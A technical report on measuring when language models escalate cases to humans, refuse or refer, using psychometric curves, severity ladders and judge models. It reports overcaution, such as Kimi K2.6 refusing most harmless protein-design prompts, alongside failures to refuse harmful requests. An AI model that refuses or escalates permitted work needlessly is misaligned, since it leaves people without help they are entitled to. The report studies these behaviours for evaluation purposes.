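# Estimating the Escalation Thresholds of Language Models with Adaptive Staircases

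## What an escalation threshold is and why to measure one

A language model that handles cases for someone, such as expense claims or patient messages, deals with most of them alone but will hand one to a person if it is serious enough. The escalation threshold is the severity at which the model does this half the time. Psychologists have long measured similar thresholds in people, such as the faintest light a person can see. Their methods, known as psychophysics, apply fairly directly to language models. An experimenter varies one quantity, records a yes or no each time, and works out where the answer changes.

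### A company's threshold and a model's

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios of gun violence. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and injured 27 others.

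Sixteen days later OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. The reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which the company then required before going to the police. OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, so that a case could qualify even if the user never discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account under the new criteria. She said the revision began "several months" before the letter, which puts its start before the shooting.

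So the same conversations fell below the threshold in June 2025 and above it in February 2026, because OpenAI had lowered it. OpenAI could choose its own threshold because, as Van Dort points out, no Canadian or American law required the company to report. A lower threshold also has a drawback, since it sends police to people who may have done nothing illegal. Nobody has shown that a report in 2025 would have prevented the killings.

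A model has an escalation threshold too. An assistant that checks invoices and can message a supervisor will report problems at some levels of severity and not at others. Usually nobody has written that threshold down. It depends on the model's training, the operator's instructions and the wording of the case, and the developer may not know where it is. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) found large differences between the thresholds of eight models, even within one family.

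An operator can write a rule such as "report any discrepancy over 1,000 dollars", and that may be enough when severity depends only on one number in one field. Most cases are more complicated, and even with a rule, somebody has to check that the model follows it.

### Escalation, refusal and referral

Handing a case over is only one way a model can respond when it stops simply helping. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes three responses.

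- **Refusal:** the model declines to do what the user asked. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions or planning that could meaningfully enable violence.
- **Referral:** the model directs the user to outside help. To someone at risk of self-harm, ChatGPT shows local crisis resources and suggests talking to a mental health professional.
- **Escalation:** the case itself goes to a human or an authority. OpenAI's detection systems pass flagged conversations to trained reviewers, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

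OpenAI calls that last step a "referral" to law enforcement. In this report's terms it is an escalation, because someone other than the user receives the case. A referral leaves the user to decide whether to make contact, and a refusal informs no one else. OpenAI's chat model refuses and refers, while separate systems and staff escalate. An office assistant with access to email could do all three by itself.

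The three responses can also diverge sharply. In December 2026 OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the lawsuits over the shooting. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, the company said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These are a defendant's figures at third hand, so they deserve some caution. If they are roughly right, the account received many refusals and referrals but never reached the bar for a call to the police. Each response needs its own threshold, because a test that grouped all three as "the model responded safely" would have missed this difference.

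### Why one overall rate is not enough

Escalations are most obviously reported as a count or a rate. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) observed that the company gave no baseline, which makes the number nearly impossible to interpret. It would rise if OpenAI lowered its bar for referral or if more users wrote threatening things while the bar stayed the same.

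A rate on a fixed set of prompts is better because every model gets the same cases, but it still averages over trivial and serious ones. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, showed how much this can distort a comparison. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each: one about a harmless human protein, one about a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one about a protein from the most tightly controlled organisms and toxins. Only the biological risk differed between versions. Across 19 models, the overall refusal rate ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

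Those overall rates put the models in the wrong order. Grok 4.20 was the best at telling the versions apart, measured as its refusal rate on the riskiest version minus its rate on the harmless one, but it ranked only seventh by overall refusals. Kimi K2.6 ranked first, refusing about 95% of all prompts. Since a third of the prompts were harmless, it must have refused more than four fifths of those as well. Someone who read only the overall rates would have taken Kimi for the most careful model in the set.

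Splitting the prompts into three tiers is enough to expose this, but it doesn't show where between the tiers a model changes its behavior, or how suddenly. Measuring that requires cases graded on a finer scale and a curve fitted to the results.

### The psychometric function

The curve is the psychometric function. For each level of severity it gives the probability that the model escalates. A common version is an S-shaped logistic curve with an allowance for error at both ends:

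P(x) = g + (1 − g − l) / (1 + exp(−(x − a)/b))

- **x** is the severity of the case, as a number on some scale.
- **P(x)** is the probability that the model escalates a case of that severity.
- **a** is the midpoint, the severity at which the curve has climbed halfway from its floor to its ceiling.
- **b** is the spread. A small b means a steep curve, and so a model that switches abruptly; a large b means a long stretch of severities where the model might do either.
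- **g** is the floor rate, how often the model escalates cases that are plainly trivial.
- **l** is the ceiling error, how often it fails to escalate even the gravest.
- **exp** is the exponential function.

Papers on human perception use the same four parameters under other names. For example, *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry* calls g the false-positive rate and l the lapse rate, and uses a slope equal to 1/b instead of the spread b. Because a larger slope means a smaller spread, anyone comparing results across papers should check which of the two each paper reports.

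The threshold is the severity at which P(x) reaches a chosen probability, 50% by default. If g and l are both zero, the threshold is a.

Now for an example, which is invented. An office assistant is reconciling accounts and finds that money is missing. It can report this to a supervisor, which counts as escalation, or carry on with its work. Severity x is the base-10 logarithm of the missing dollars, so that 100 dollars is x = 2, 1,000 dollars is x = 3, and each whole step means ten times as much money. Suppose the true curve has its midpoint at a = 3 and a spread of b = 0.3, with no errors at the floor or the ceiling. The invented assistant then behaves like this:

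| Missing money | Severity x | Probability of escalation |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 | 3% |
| $316 | 2.5 | 16% |
| $1,000 | 3 | 50% |
| $3,162 | 3.5 | 84% |
| $10,000 | 4 | 97% |

The threshold is 1,000 dollars, but the probability of a report rises gradually, from 10% at about 220 dollars to 90% at about 4,560. Within that twentyfold range, whether the assistant reports a given case is partly random. An assistant with the same threshold but a spread of 0.1 would go from 10% to 90% between about 600 and 1,660 dollars, and a supervisor might reasonably prefer it.

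Overall escalation rates can mislead. On a test set in which half the cases involve 100 dollars and half involve 10,000, the same invented assistant escalates 50% of them. If four fifths of the cases are small, its rate drops to 22%. On the even set, an assistant with a threshold of 500 dollars escalates 54% of cases, and one with a threshold of 2,000 dollars escalates 46%. The thresholds differ fourfold but the rates differ by only eight points, because almost none of the test cases are near the thresholds. An assistant that ignored the amount and escalated at random half the time would also score 50%, the same as the original assistant on the even set.

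Errors at the two ends of the curve matter because they move the point where it crosses 50%. Suppose that the assistant also reported one trivial discrepancy in ten, so that g = 0.1. The midpoint a stays at 1,000 dollars, but the curve now crosses 50% at about 860. This shift is small, but it grows with the error, and errors in real models can be much larger. Weidener and colleagues also ran 15 requests that any well-aligned model should refuse, five times each. GLM-5 failed to refuse in 20 of the 75 trials, a ceiling error of about 27%. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once. A model that refuses this rarely has no 50% threshold anywhere on the scale, so any threshold a fitting program reports for it is an extrapolation.

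### From human observers to language models

Testing artificial agents this way predates the current language models. In 2018, Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues at DeepMind built *Psychlab*, a simulated psychology laboratory inside a 3D video game. An agent stood in front of a virtual monitor and answered by turning its gaze, while a staircase, a procedure that picks each test level from the responses so far, adjusted the difficulty. On a standard eye test, the team's game-playing agent had worse visual acuity than a human at the same screen resolution, which ordinary game scores would not have revealed. The team argued that thresholds are practical because they come in the units of the task. A buyer who needs an agent to read signs of a certain size can use an acuity threshold directly, but can do very little with an average reward. A threshold in dollars is useful for the same reason.

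Researchers have since used psychometric curves to study language models, so far mostly by testing at levels fixed in advance. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) showed models faint patterns at 160 levels of contrast and fitted curves to find the 50% points. The results depended heavily on how they phrased the question.

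In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a decision closer to escalation. They asked 44 open models whether using a certain tool was wise in a given situation, with seven graded levels of evidence in favor. They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's answers and found where it crossed one half. Most of the models they could measure well did not follow a smooth curve. Their yes-rates jumped at one point and stayed flat on either side. In 9 of those 21 models, the yes-rate never reached one half, so the crossing came from the fitted curve rather than the data. The same could happen when fitting a logistic curve to escalations.

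Two other studies use similar terms for different things. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026), "escalation" refers to the user's behavior, which becomes more abusive over five fixed steps in conversations with eight model configurations. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026), the "refusal threshold" is the criterion, a measure of how readily a model refuses overall, rather than a point on a scale of severity.

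Searches of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no published study that runs a classical staircase on a language model's escalations, refusals or referrals. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) comes closest, with an adaptive search called probabilistic bisection. The search adapts as a staircase does, but it varies the strength of interference with a model's internal activity, rather than the severity of a case, to find the level at which the model's answers degrade to a set score. AI companies may well have run staircases privately.

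The gap is a little surprising because the method's appeal is well known. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) gives the usual reason for using it in human experiments: when only a single threshold is needed, an adaptive procedure finds it in fewer trials than a fixed set of levels. Perhaps trials on language models have been too cheap for anyone to bother reducing their number. They cost more when each one is a long agent task and a second language model, called a judge model, labels the outcome. Escalation matters most in those settings. For now, the expectation that staircases will save trials on language models rests on experience with human observers and on simulation.

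## Building a severity ladder and scoring the replies

Sweeps and staircases both need a severity ladder, a set of test cases that differ only in severity and are ordered from harmless to grave. A case's position on the ladder is the x in the psychometric function. A fitting program will return a threshold for any x values, so whether the threshold means anything depends on how well the tester builds the ladder before the first trial.

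### Three kinds of scale

The most useful ladders use a measurable quantity, such as missing money, the dose of a drug or the stated probability that an answer is wrong, because differences on these scales have meaning outside the test. If one model's threshold is 500 dollars and another's is 2,000, the second lets losses four times as large pass without escalating them, and a supervisor can work out what that costs.

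Suicide risk has no such unit, so clinicians grade it on ordered scales. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale is perhaps the best known. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) based a four-level scale on it. One of them, a psychiatrist, used the new scale to grade 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide.

| Level | What the post contains | Usual clinical response |
|---|---|---|
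| Indicator | Mentions suicide, with no sign that the writer is at risk | Make sure resources are available |
| Ideation | Passive thoughts of death, or serious distress | Safety planning and scheduled follow-up |
| Behavior | Thoughts about a method, or access to means | Prompt evaluation, limiting access to means |
| Attempt | A past or imminent attempt | Emergency care |

Three psychiatrists rated 20 posts separately and never differed by more than one level, so the order of the levels is fairly solid, at least for this small sample. But nobody knows whether the step from Ideation to Behavior is as large as the step from Behavior to Attempt.

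The levels have an order but no known distances between them, so a threshold's numerical value depends on how the tester numbers them. Suppose a model escalates 5%, 20%, 70% and 95% of cases at the four levels. If the levels are numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, a straight line between the middle two points crosses 50% at 2.6. Numbering them 1, 2, 5 and 10 preserves the order but moves the crossing to 3.8. The data therefore show only that the threshold lies between Ideation and Behavior. The spread has no meaning on such a scale. Two models can still be compared on the same ladder if one switches at an earlier level than the other.

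When no accepted scale exists, as with the seriousness of a workplace complaint, the tester can ask a panel to rate each case from 0 to 100 and average the ratings. The meaning of the gap between 40 and 50 depends on how the panel used the scale, so it is safer to use the averages only to rank the cases. Repeatedly asking people which of two cases is worse can give some information about how far apart the cases are in severity, but only under assumptions about how people make such comparisons.

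The automated graders that Krishnan and colleagues tested would put many cases at the wrong level of a severity ladder. OpenAI's moderation service separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones well, with an F1 score of 0.86 (a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). Across all four levels, its average F1 was only 0.40, largely because it put too many posts in the most severe category. The best general language models did better when the prompt spelled out the clinical criteria, but still reached only 0.56.

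### Spacing the levels by ratio

Testers usually space numerical ladders by ratio, so that each level is a fixed multiple of the one below. They do this mainly because it covers a wide range with few levels. Suppose someone tests the invented office assistant at 1,000 dollars, 2,000 dollars and so on up to 10,000. The lowest of these ten levels is already at the threshold, and at eight of them the assistant escalates between 83% and 97% of the time. Steps of half a power of ten, from 10 dollars to 100,000, give nine levels, with four on each side of the threshold.

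Ratio spacing also fits how people perceive quantities. Weber's law holds that the smallest difference a person can notice is a constant fraction of the starting amount, so an extra 100 dollars is much easier to notice when added to 100 dollars than to 10,000. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, looked for the same pattern in three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

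In all three models, the distance between the internal representations of two numbers depended on their ratio, so 10 and 20 were roughly as far apart as 100 and 200. Cacioli also asked the models which of two quantities was larger, in mixed formats such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when one quantity was 5% larger to 89% when it was three times as large. Qwen's answers also depended on the ratio, but Mistral's depended more on the absolute difference. With durations and distances, Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing, even though their internal representations were logarithmic there too.

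This makes a log scale a sensible default for a money ladder but supports little else, because Cacioli tested comparisons, with numbers mostly up to 1,000, and didn't test decisions about whether to report something. The Mistral result is a reason not to infer behavior from internal geometry. The failures with durations and distances may have come from mixed units, since the models had to compare minutes with hours, for example. A ladder should therefore use one unit throughout.

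Probabilities need slightly different treatment because they are bounded by 0 and 1. An increase from 1% to 2% in the chance of error doubles the risk, while an increase from 98% to 99% halves the chance of being right. Equal steps in the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), account for both effects.

### Changing severity and nothing else

With a physical quantity, the tester can write one case and change one number. In the invented example, every case could describe a shortfall in this month's travel account and vary only the amount, keeping the supervisor, instructions, and company size the same. Company size matters because a loss of 10,000 dollars is a crisis for a café but trivial for a bank. When there is no number to change, the tester can swap a single element, as Weidener and colleagues did when they varied only the protein in each task.

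Alarming words are the hardest thing to control. Grave cases tend to contain words like "stolen" and "fraud", and a model may react to those rather than to the facts. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. One small model, Phi-4-mini, failed to engage with 21% to 28% of them, depending on the dataset. The team traced these refusals partly to a pattern of internal activity extracted from ordinary harmful requests, none of which concerned suicide. Most of the posters were expressing distress, so the model was probably reacting to something their posts shared with dangerous requests, quite possibly vocabulary.

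A tester can check for this with a few cases that pair a small loss with strong wording and a large loss with mild wording, such as 40 dollars "stolen" and 40,000 dollars "unaccounted for". If the model reports the first and ignores the second, the ladder has been measuring its response to word choice rather than to severity.

When a case is a whole conversation, it is impossible to hold everything except severity fixed. VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, uses a second language model to play the user from a written profile. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe a version with 100 profiles: 30 each at high, medium and low risk, and 10 at no risk as a control group. They assigned the other characteristics, such as age and social isolation, at random within each group, so these still vary but no longer rise systematically with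 severity.

The conversation may not convey the risk level specified in the profile. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an earlier version with ten profiles at four risk levels, from none to immediate. Clinicians read the finished conversations and judged the user's risk for themselves. They picked the intended level in 72% of ratings, and in 53 of the 59 mismatches they saw less risk than the profile specified. If some of a ladder's "high" cases really contain low risk, the chatbot will look slower to react than it is.

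Openness was a bigger problem. The profiles also specified how freely the user would disclose suicidal thoughts, and clinicians agreed with the intended level in only 37% of ratings. A more open user is easier to recognize as being at risk, so openness can be mistaken for severity. An easy remedy is to have someone who didn't write the cases sort them by severity before testing, without seeing the intended order.

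### Finding a range that contains the threshold

A ladder has to run from cases the model almost never escalates to cases it almost always does. A pilot can check this, and 20 trials at each end is a reasonable start, though no escalations in 20 trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. For the invented assistant, 10 dollars and 100,000 dollars would do as the ends, with escalation rates of about 0.1% and 99.9%. If the model escalates at the bottom, the tester adds more trivial cases, and if it keeps escalating on those, it has a floor rate. If the model rarely escalates at the top, the tester adds more serious cases.

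Sometimes a ladder contains no threshold. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ran a five-level ladder of requests on OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and recorded refusals. The example given for the ladder is about money:

1. Setting a monthly budget.
2. Moving money between one's own accounts to avoid a fee.
3. Splitting cash deposits to stay under the reporting threshold.
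4. Hiding business income from the tax authority.
5. Laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale.

The model's refusal rates across the ladder's five levels were 0%, 17%, 0%, 17% and 17%, all far below 50%. If each level had six items, which would explain the recurring 17%, a fitted logistic curve would cross 50% near level 9, beyond the top of the ladder. The correct result to report is a 17% refusal rate at the top level and no threshold within the range.

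Reblitz-Richardson attributes the result to the model, whose refusals seem to depend more on surface signs of harm than on the user's intent. That may be right, but the result also depends on the ladder. The model has no threshold on this ladder, but it refused 62% of a separate set of 100 harmful requests, so it might well have a threshold on a ladder that ended in requests for toxin recipes, for example. The examples also show how hard it is to change severity alone. The words "launder" and "illegal" appear only at the top of the ladder, and the activity changes from level to level.

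### Deciding what counts before testing

Raters can agree almost perfectly when the response they are scoring is well defined. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), two people used a written scheme to label 100 replies as compliant or not, and they agreed on every one. A vaguer definition can invalidate a study even when its results look excellent.

*The Curve Was Stable. The Judgment Was Not* (Kim, 2026) gives an unusually frank account of such a case. Kim studied how models respond to moral dilemmas, focusing on what he calls interpretative collapse, in which a model stops considering both sides of the conflict and falls back on a response such as generic reassurance. Kim collected more than 9,000 replies from three model families and measured how the rate of collapse changed as the models' output became more random. The fitted curves had an adjusted R² of 0.93 to 0.94, which means they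 accounted for nearly all of the variation.

Three trained raters had each labeled 1,500 of the replies. Any two of them agreed about 57% of the time. Cohen's kappa compares such a figure with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kim's raters had a kappa of about 0.04 to 0.05, which implies that they would have agreed about 55% of the time by chance alone. Kim cautions that a good model fit does not resolve disagreement about what is being measured. Averages over thousands of labels can trace a smooth curve even when the individual labels are nearly worthless.

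Escalation is easier to define than interpretative collapse. If the office assistant works through software, the message log shows whether anything reached the supervisor. Most of the difficulty in scoring comes from partial replies. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), agreement between two annotators was 97% for refusals, 79% for compliance and 49% for partial refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), annotators disagreed on about 11% of replies, which typically asked for clarification or stated a limitation and then offered some help.

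Mixed replies probably cluster near the threshold, where the model escalates in some trials and not in others, so how the tester counts them can change the estimated threshold. Suppose that at 1,000 dollars the invented assistant messages the supervisor in half of the trials, and in another fifth only mentions the shortfall in the last line of its summary. If those mentions count as escalations, the rate at 1,000 dollars is 70% and the threshold is lower. Either rule is defensible if the tester picks it before seeing the data, but reporting the threshold under both is better.

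Other researchers have written rules worth copying. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, a reply stripped of anything usable as refusal, and a reply that only asks for clarification as ambiguous. Goel and colleagues count a referral as "deferral" only if it replaces a real answer, which suits their question of whether the model left the person without a proper response. Someone measuring a referral threshold would also need to count referrals that accompany an answer. The simplest solution is to give every reply three separate yes-or-no labels, for escalation, refusal and referral, and fit a curve to each.

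### Choosing and checking a judge model

Thousands of replies are too many to label by hand, so most testers use a judge model. Searching for set phrases such as "I can't help" takes less compute, but it matched human labels less well than a trained classifier did in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*.

VERA-MH includes one of the more thorough checks of a judge model. Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two raters. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77. Agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81 for the judge model, GPT-4o, and between 0.77 and 0.82 for three other judges. All the clinicians worked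 for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and had trained on its scoring guide, so outsiders might agree less.

In the later version, Belli and colleagues ask the judge up to 35 short questions, mostly yes or no, and each answer determines the next question. They found that this structure made clinicians more consistent with one another and with the judge. VERA-MH scores only the chatbot's text, not any handover to staff behind the scenes, so in this report's terms it can show whether a chatbot refers a user but not whether the system escalates the case.

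A judge should come from a different family than the model under test. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several earlier studies that found judges favor output from their own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong sign of this bias, but it is easy to avoid. *CoEval* (2026) drops any judge that shares a vendor with the tested model, and Bentley and colleagues advise against letting a model family judge itself.

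Judges make errors in both directions. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) used a panel of three judges that matched human labels on 45 of 50 replies, and in all five errors the panel counted a reply as a refusal when people had not. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 81 matches out of 89 on a sample with many deliberately hard cases, and 7 of the 8 errors again overcounted refusals. Other judges miss failures. The VERA-MH judges caught 77% to 85% of the ratings that clinicians had put in the most harmful category. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring business agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the failures.

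### How judge errors change the curve

These errors look exactly like errors by the model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula. Let q₁ be the share of real escalations that the judge labels correctly, and q₀ the share of non-escalations that it labels correctly. If the true escalation rate at some severity is P(x), the judge will on average report

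(1 − q₀) + (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × P(x)

For a model with no errors of its own, this is a psychometric function with a floor rate of 1 − q₀ and a ceiling error of 1 − q₁. The table applies it to the invented assistant with two invented judges. Judge A labels 30% of non-escalations as escalations and misses 10% of real ones, the error rates Lee and colleagues use as their illustration. Judge B never labels a non-escalation as an escalation but misses 40% of real ones.

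| Missing money | True rate | Judge A reports | Judge B reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 3% | 32% | 2% |
| $316 | 16% | 40% | 10% |
| $1,000 | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| $3,162 | 84% | 80% | 50% |
| $10,000 | 97% | 88% | 58% |
| **50% point** | **$1,000** | **$620** | **$3,040** |

Judge A's scores give a floor rate of 30%, which makes the assistant appear to escalate too readily, while Judge B's scores make it appear to miss cases it should escalate. Their threshold estimates differ almost fivefold, though both judges scored the same replies. A judge that caught only a fifth of escalations would never report a rate above 20%, and the tester would conclude that no threshold existed.

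The easiest way to tell a judge's errors from the model's is to have people read replies from both ends of the ladder. If they find no escalations among the 100-dollar cases, the floor comes from the judge's errors. Hiding the amounts where possible helps, because a reader who sees 100,000 dollars may expect an escalation and read one into the reply.

With enough human labels, the tester can also reverse the formula:

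true rate = (reported rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Judge A's 60% at 1,000 dollars then becomes (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 50%, as it should. For a judge this poor and a reported rate of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that it takes about 200 human labels to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than guessing, because q₀ + q₁ is then close to 1 and the denominator is close to zero.

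The correction also assumes that the judge errs equally often at every severity. It may err more often in the middle of the ladder, where replies are probably muddled, than at the ends, where they are clear. Some of the human labels should therefore come from near the threshold, even though people agree least on those replies.

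## Testing at fixed levels: constant stimuli and the method of limits

Once the ladder and the scoring rules are ready, the tester has to choose which levels to run and how many times to run each. The simplest plan is to fix both before the first trial. Psychologists call this the method of constant stimuli, and *Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures* (Treutwein, 1995) traces it to Gustav Fechner, the German physicist who founded psychophysics in 1860.

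### Running constant stimuli

1. Choose five to nine levels that run from rare to near-certain escalation.
2. Plan at least 20 trials at each level.
3. Shuffle all the trials together and run each one in a fresh conversation, with no earlier test turns in the model's context.
4. Plot the proportion escalated at each level and find where it passes 50%.

*Psychophysical Methods* (Ehrenstein and Ehrenstein) gives the numbers in the first two steps as the usual ones for human observers. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) repeats a common rule of thumb that the levels should cover the range from about 10% to 90% positive responses. For the invented office assistant, that range is roughly 220 to 4,560 dollars.

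Suppose the invented assistant escalates 8 of 20 cases at 1,000 dollars (x = 3) and 16 of 20 at 3,162 dollars (x = 3.5). A straight line between those two points crosses 50% at

3 + 0.5 × (50 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 3.125

which is about 1,330 dollars. The true threshold is 1,000 dollars, and the difference is pure chance. If the true escalation rate at some level is p, the rate observed in n trials has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). At the threshold that is 11 percentage points for 20 trials and 3 points for 250. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues ran only ten trials per condition in their contrast tests, which gives 16 points, but a curve fitted across many levels evens out much of this noise.

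Shuffling the trials keeps human subjects from predicting what comes next. A model that sees each case in a fresh conversation can't make such predictions, but shuffling still helps because the provider might update the model halfway through the test. If the most severe cases all ran last, the effect of the update would look like an effect of severity. Shuffling spreads that effect over all the levels but doesn't reveal it, so the tester should also record when each trial ran and compare the first half with the second.

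### When fixed levels are worth the extra trials

The main drawback is that many trials provide little information. If the tester runs the invented assistant 20 times at each of nine levels from 10 to 100,000 dollars, 80 of the 180 trials fall on the two lowest and two highest levels. At each of these levels the assistant almost always responds the same way, and the 80 trials together will produce an exception only about once in every three runs of the whole test.

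Simpson (1988) claimed from simulations that constant stimuli were as efficient as adaptive methods such as staircases. Watson and Fitzhugh (1990), in *The method of constant stimuli is inefficient*, replied that his simulations did not reasonably model a real experiment, and that better ones showed adaptive methods to be much more efficient. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026) supports Watson and Fitzhugh. It simulated observers in tests of 60 to 120 trials, and with 120 trials the two best adaptive methods were 3.6 times as precise as constant stimuli.

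Fixed levels can still be the better choice for a language model in two circumstances. The first is when the tester can run many trials at once. If each trial is an agent task that takes ten minutes, 180 parallel trials take ten minutes, while a single staircase of 30 trials takes five hours because each trial has to wait for the previous one to finish. Running several staircases in parallel narrows the gap, but the trials within each staircase still have to run in sequence.

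The other is that nobody knows the shape of the curve. An adaptive method puts most of its trials near one point, so it shows little of the rest of the curve. According to Levitt, a staircase also has to assume that the response becomes steadily more likely as the level rises over the range tested. With constant stimuli, the tester can check this assumption on the plot. Since few escalation curves have been published, a first measurement of any model should probably use fixed levels.

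### The closest existing measurement

*Act or Escalate?* used fixed levels to measure something very close to an escalation threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to predict binary human decisions taken from real records: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher.

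Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model received a case and made a prediction, with one sentence of reasoning. In the second, it received its own prediction and chose either to implement it or to escalate to a human. Each case came with the stated accuracy of a simple statistical rule for cases of that kind, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. The researchers varied this stated accuracy. They sampled 250 cases per condition, or 50 when the model reasoned at length before answering.

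Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, so the axis runs the opposite way from a severity ladder. To read the results as severity, one has to use the chance of error, which is 100% minus the accuracy. A model that stops escalating only at 91% accuracy is the cautious one, because a 9% chance of error is enough to make it hand the case over about half the time. (The paper's introduction has this backwards at one point, but its results section has it right.)

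For each model, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to the escalation rates from all four tasks and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%. They call this the implicit threshold, because nobody had told the models when to escalate. GPT-5-mini's threshold was 53%, just above the accuracy of guessing between two outcomes, so it usually acted on its prediction unless the evidence was nearly useless. GPT-5-nano, from the same family, had a threshold of 91%.

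### Where the threshold ought to be

Whether 53% or 91% is better depends on what mistakes cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use a simple model with two costs. Escalating always costs the human some time, and acting on a wrong prediction costs R times as much. Acting on a correct prediction costs nothing. If the prediction has probability p of being right and escalating costs 1 unit, acting costs (1 − p) × R on average. Escalation is cheaper when

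1 < (1 − p) × R, which is the same as p < 1 − 1/R

With R = 4, the best threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. Suppose a supervisor's check costs $10 and an error costs $40. At 70% accuracy, acting costs $12 on average, so the model should escalate. At 80%, acting costs $8 on average, so the model should act.

The formula also works in reverse, and gives the cost ratio for which each model's implicit threshold would be right.

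| Model | Implicit threshold (accuracy) | As a chance of error | Cost ratio it would suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 47% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 44% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 19% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 9% | 11.1 |

By default, GPT-5-mini would escalate too rarely for an operator who considers an error ten times as bad as a check, and GPT-5-nano would escalate too often for one who considers an error only twice as bad. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT model was less cautious, so model size does not reliably predict caution.

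All of this assumes that the model estimates p correctly. If a model overestimates its accuracy by ten percentage points and applies the ideal 75% rule, it will act whenever its true accuracy is at least 65%. To infer the models' estimates of their own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy statement, recorded how often each model escalated, and found the stated accuracy that had produced the same rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

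The cost model treats the human's decision as correct by definition and weights all errors equally. But in the missing-money example, a wrong decision about 100,000 dollars costs far more than one about 100, so the best threshold for accuracy would depend on the amount.

### Thresholds above 100%

For two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the straight line crossed 50% at an accuracy above 100%, which is impossible. For example, if a model escalates 95% of cases at a stated accuracy of 60% and 65% of cases at a stated accuracy of 95%, the line through those points reaches 50% only at an accuracy of 112.5%. Such a model is best read as having no threshold on this scale, because its fitted escalation rate stays above 50% even for predictions that are certain to be right.

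A straight-line fit can give a threshold that is possible but misleading. The invented assistant's true escalation rate is exactly 50% at 1,000 dollars, but a least-squares line fitted to its true rates at five levels from 1,000 to 100,000 dollars crosses 50% at about 270 dollars. Above 10,000 dollars the rate is already near 100% and can hardly rise, which makes the fitted line less steep. An S-shaped curve would allow for this. The published thresholds are good enough to show that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano behave very differently, but a difference of a few points, such as the one between 53% and 56%, means little.

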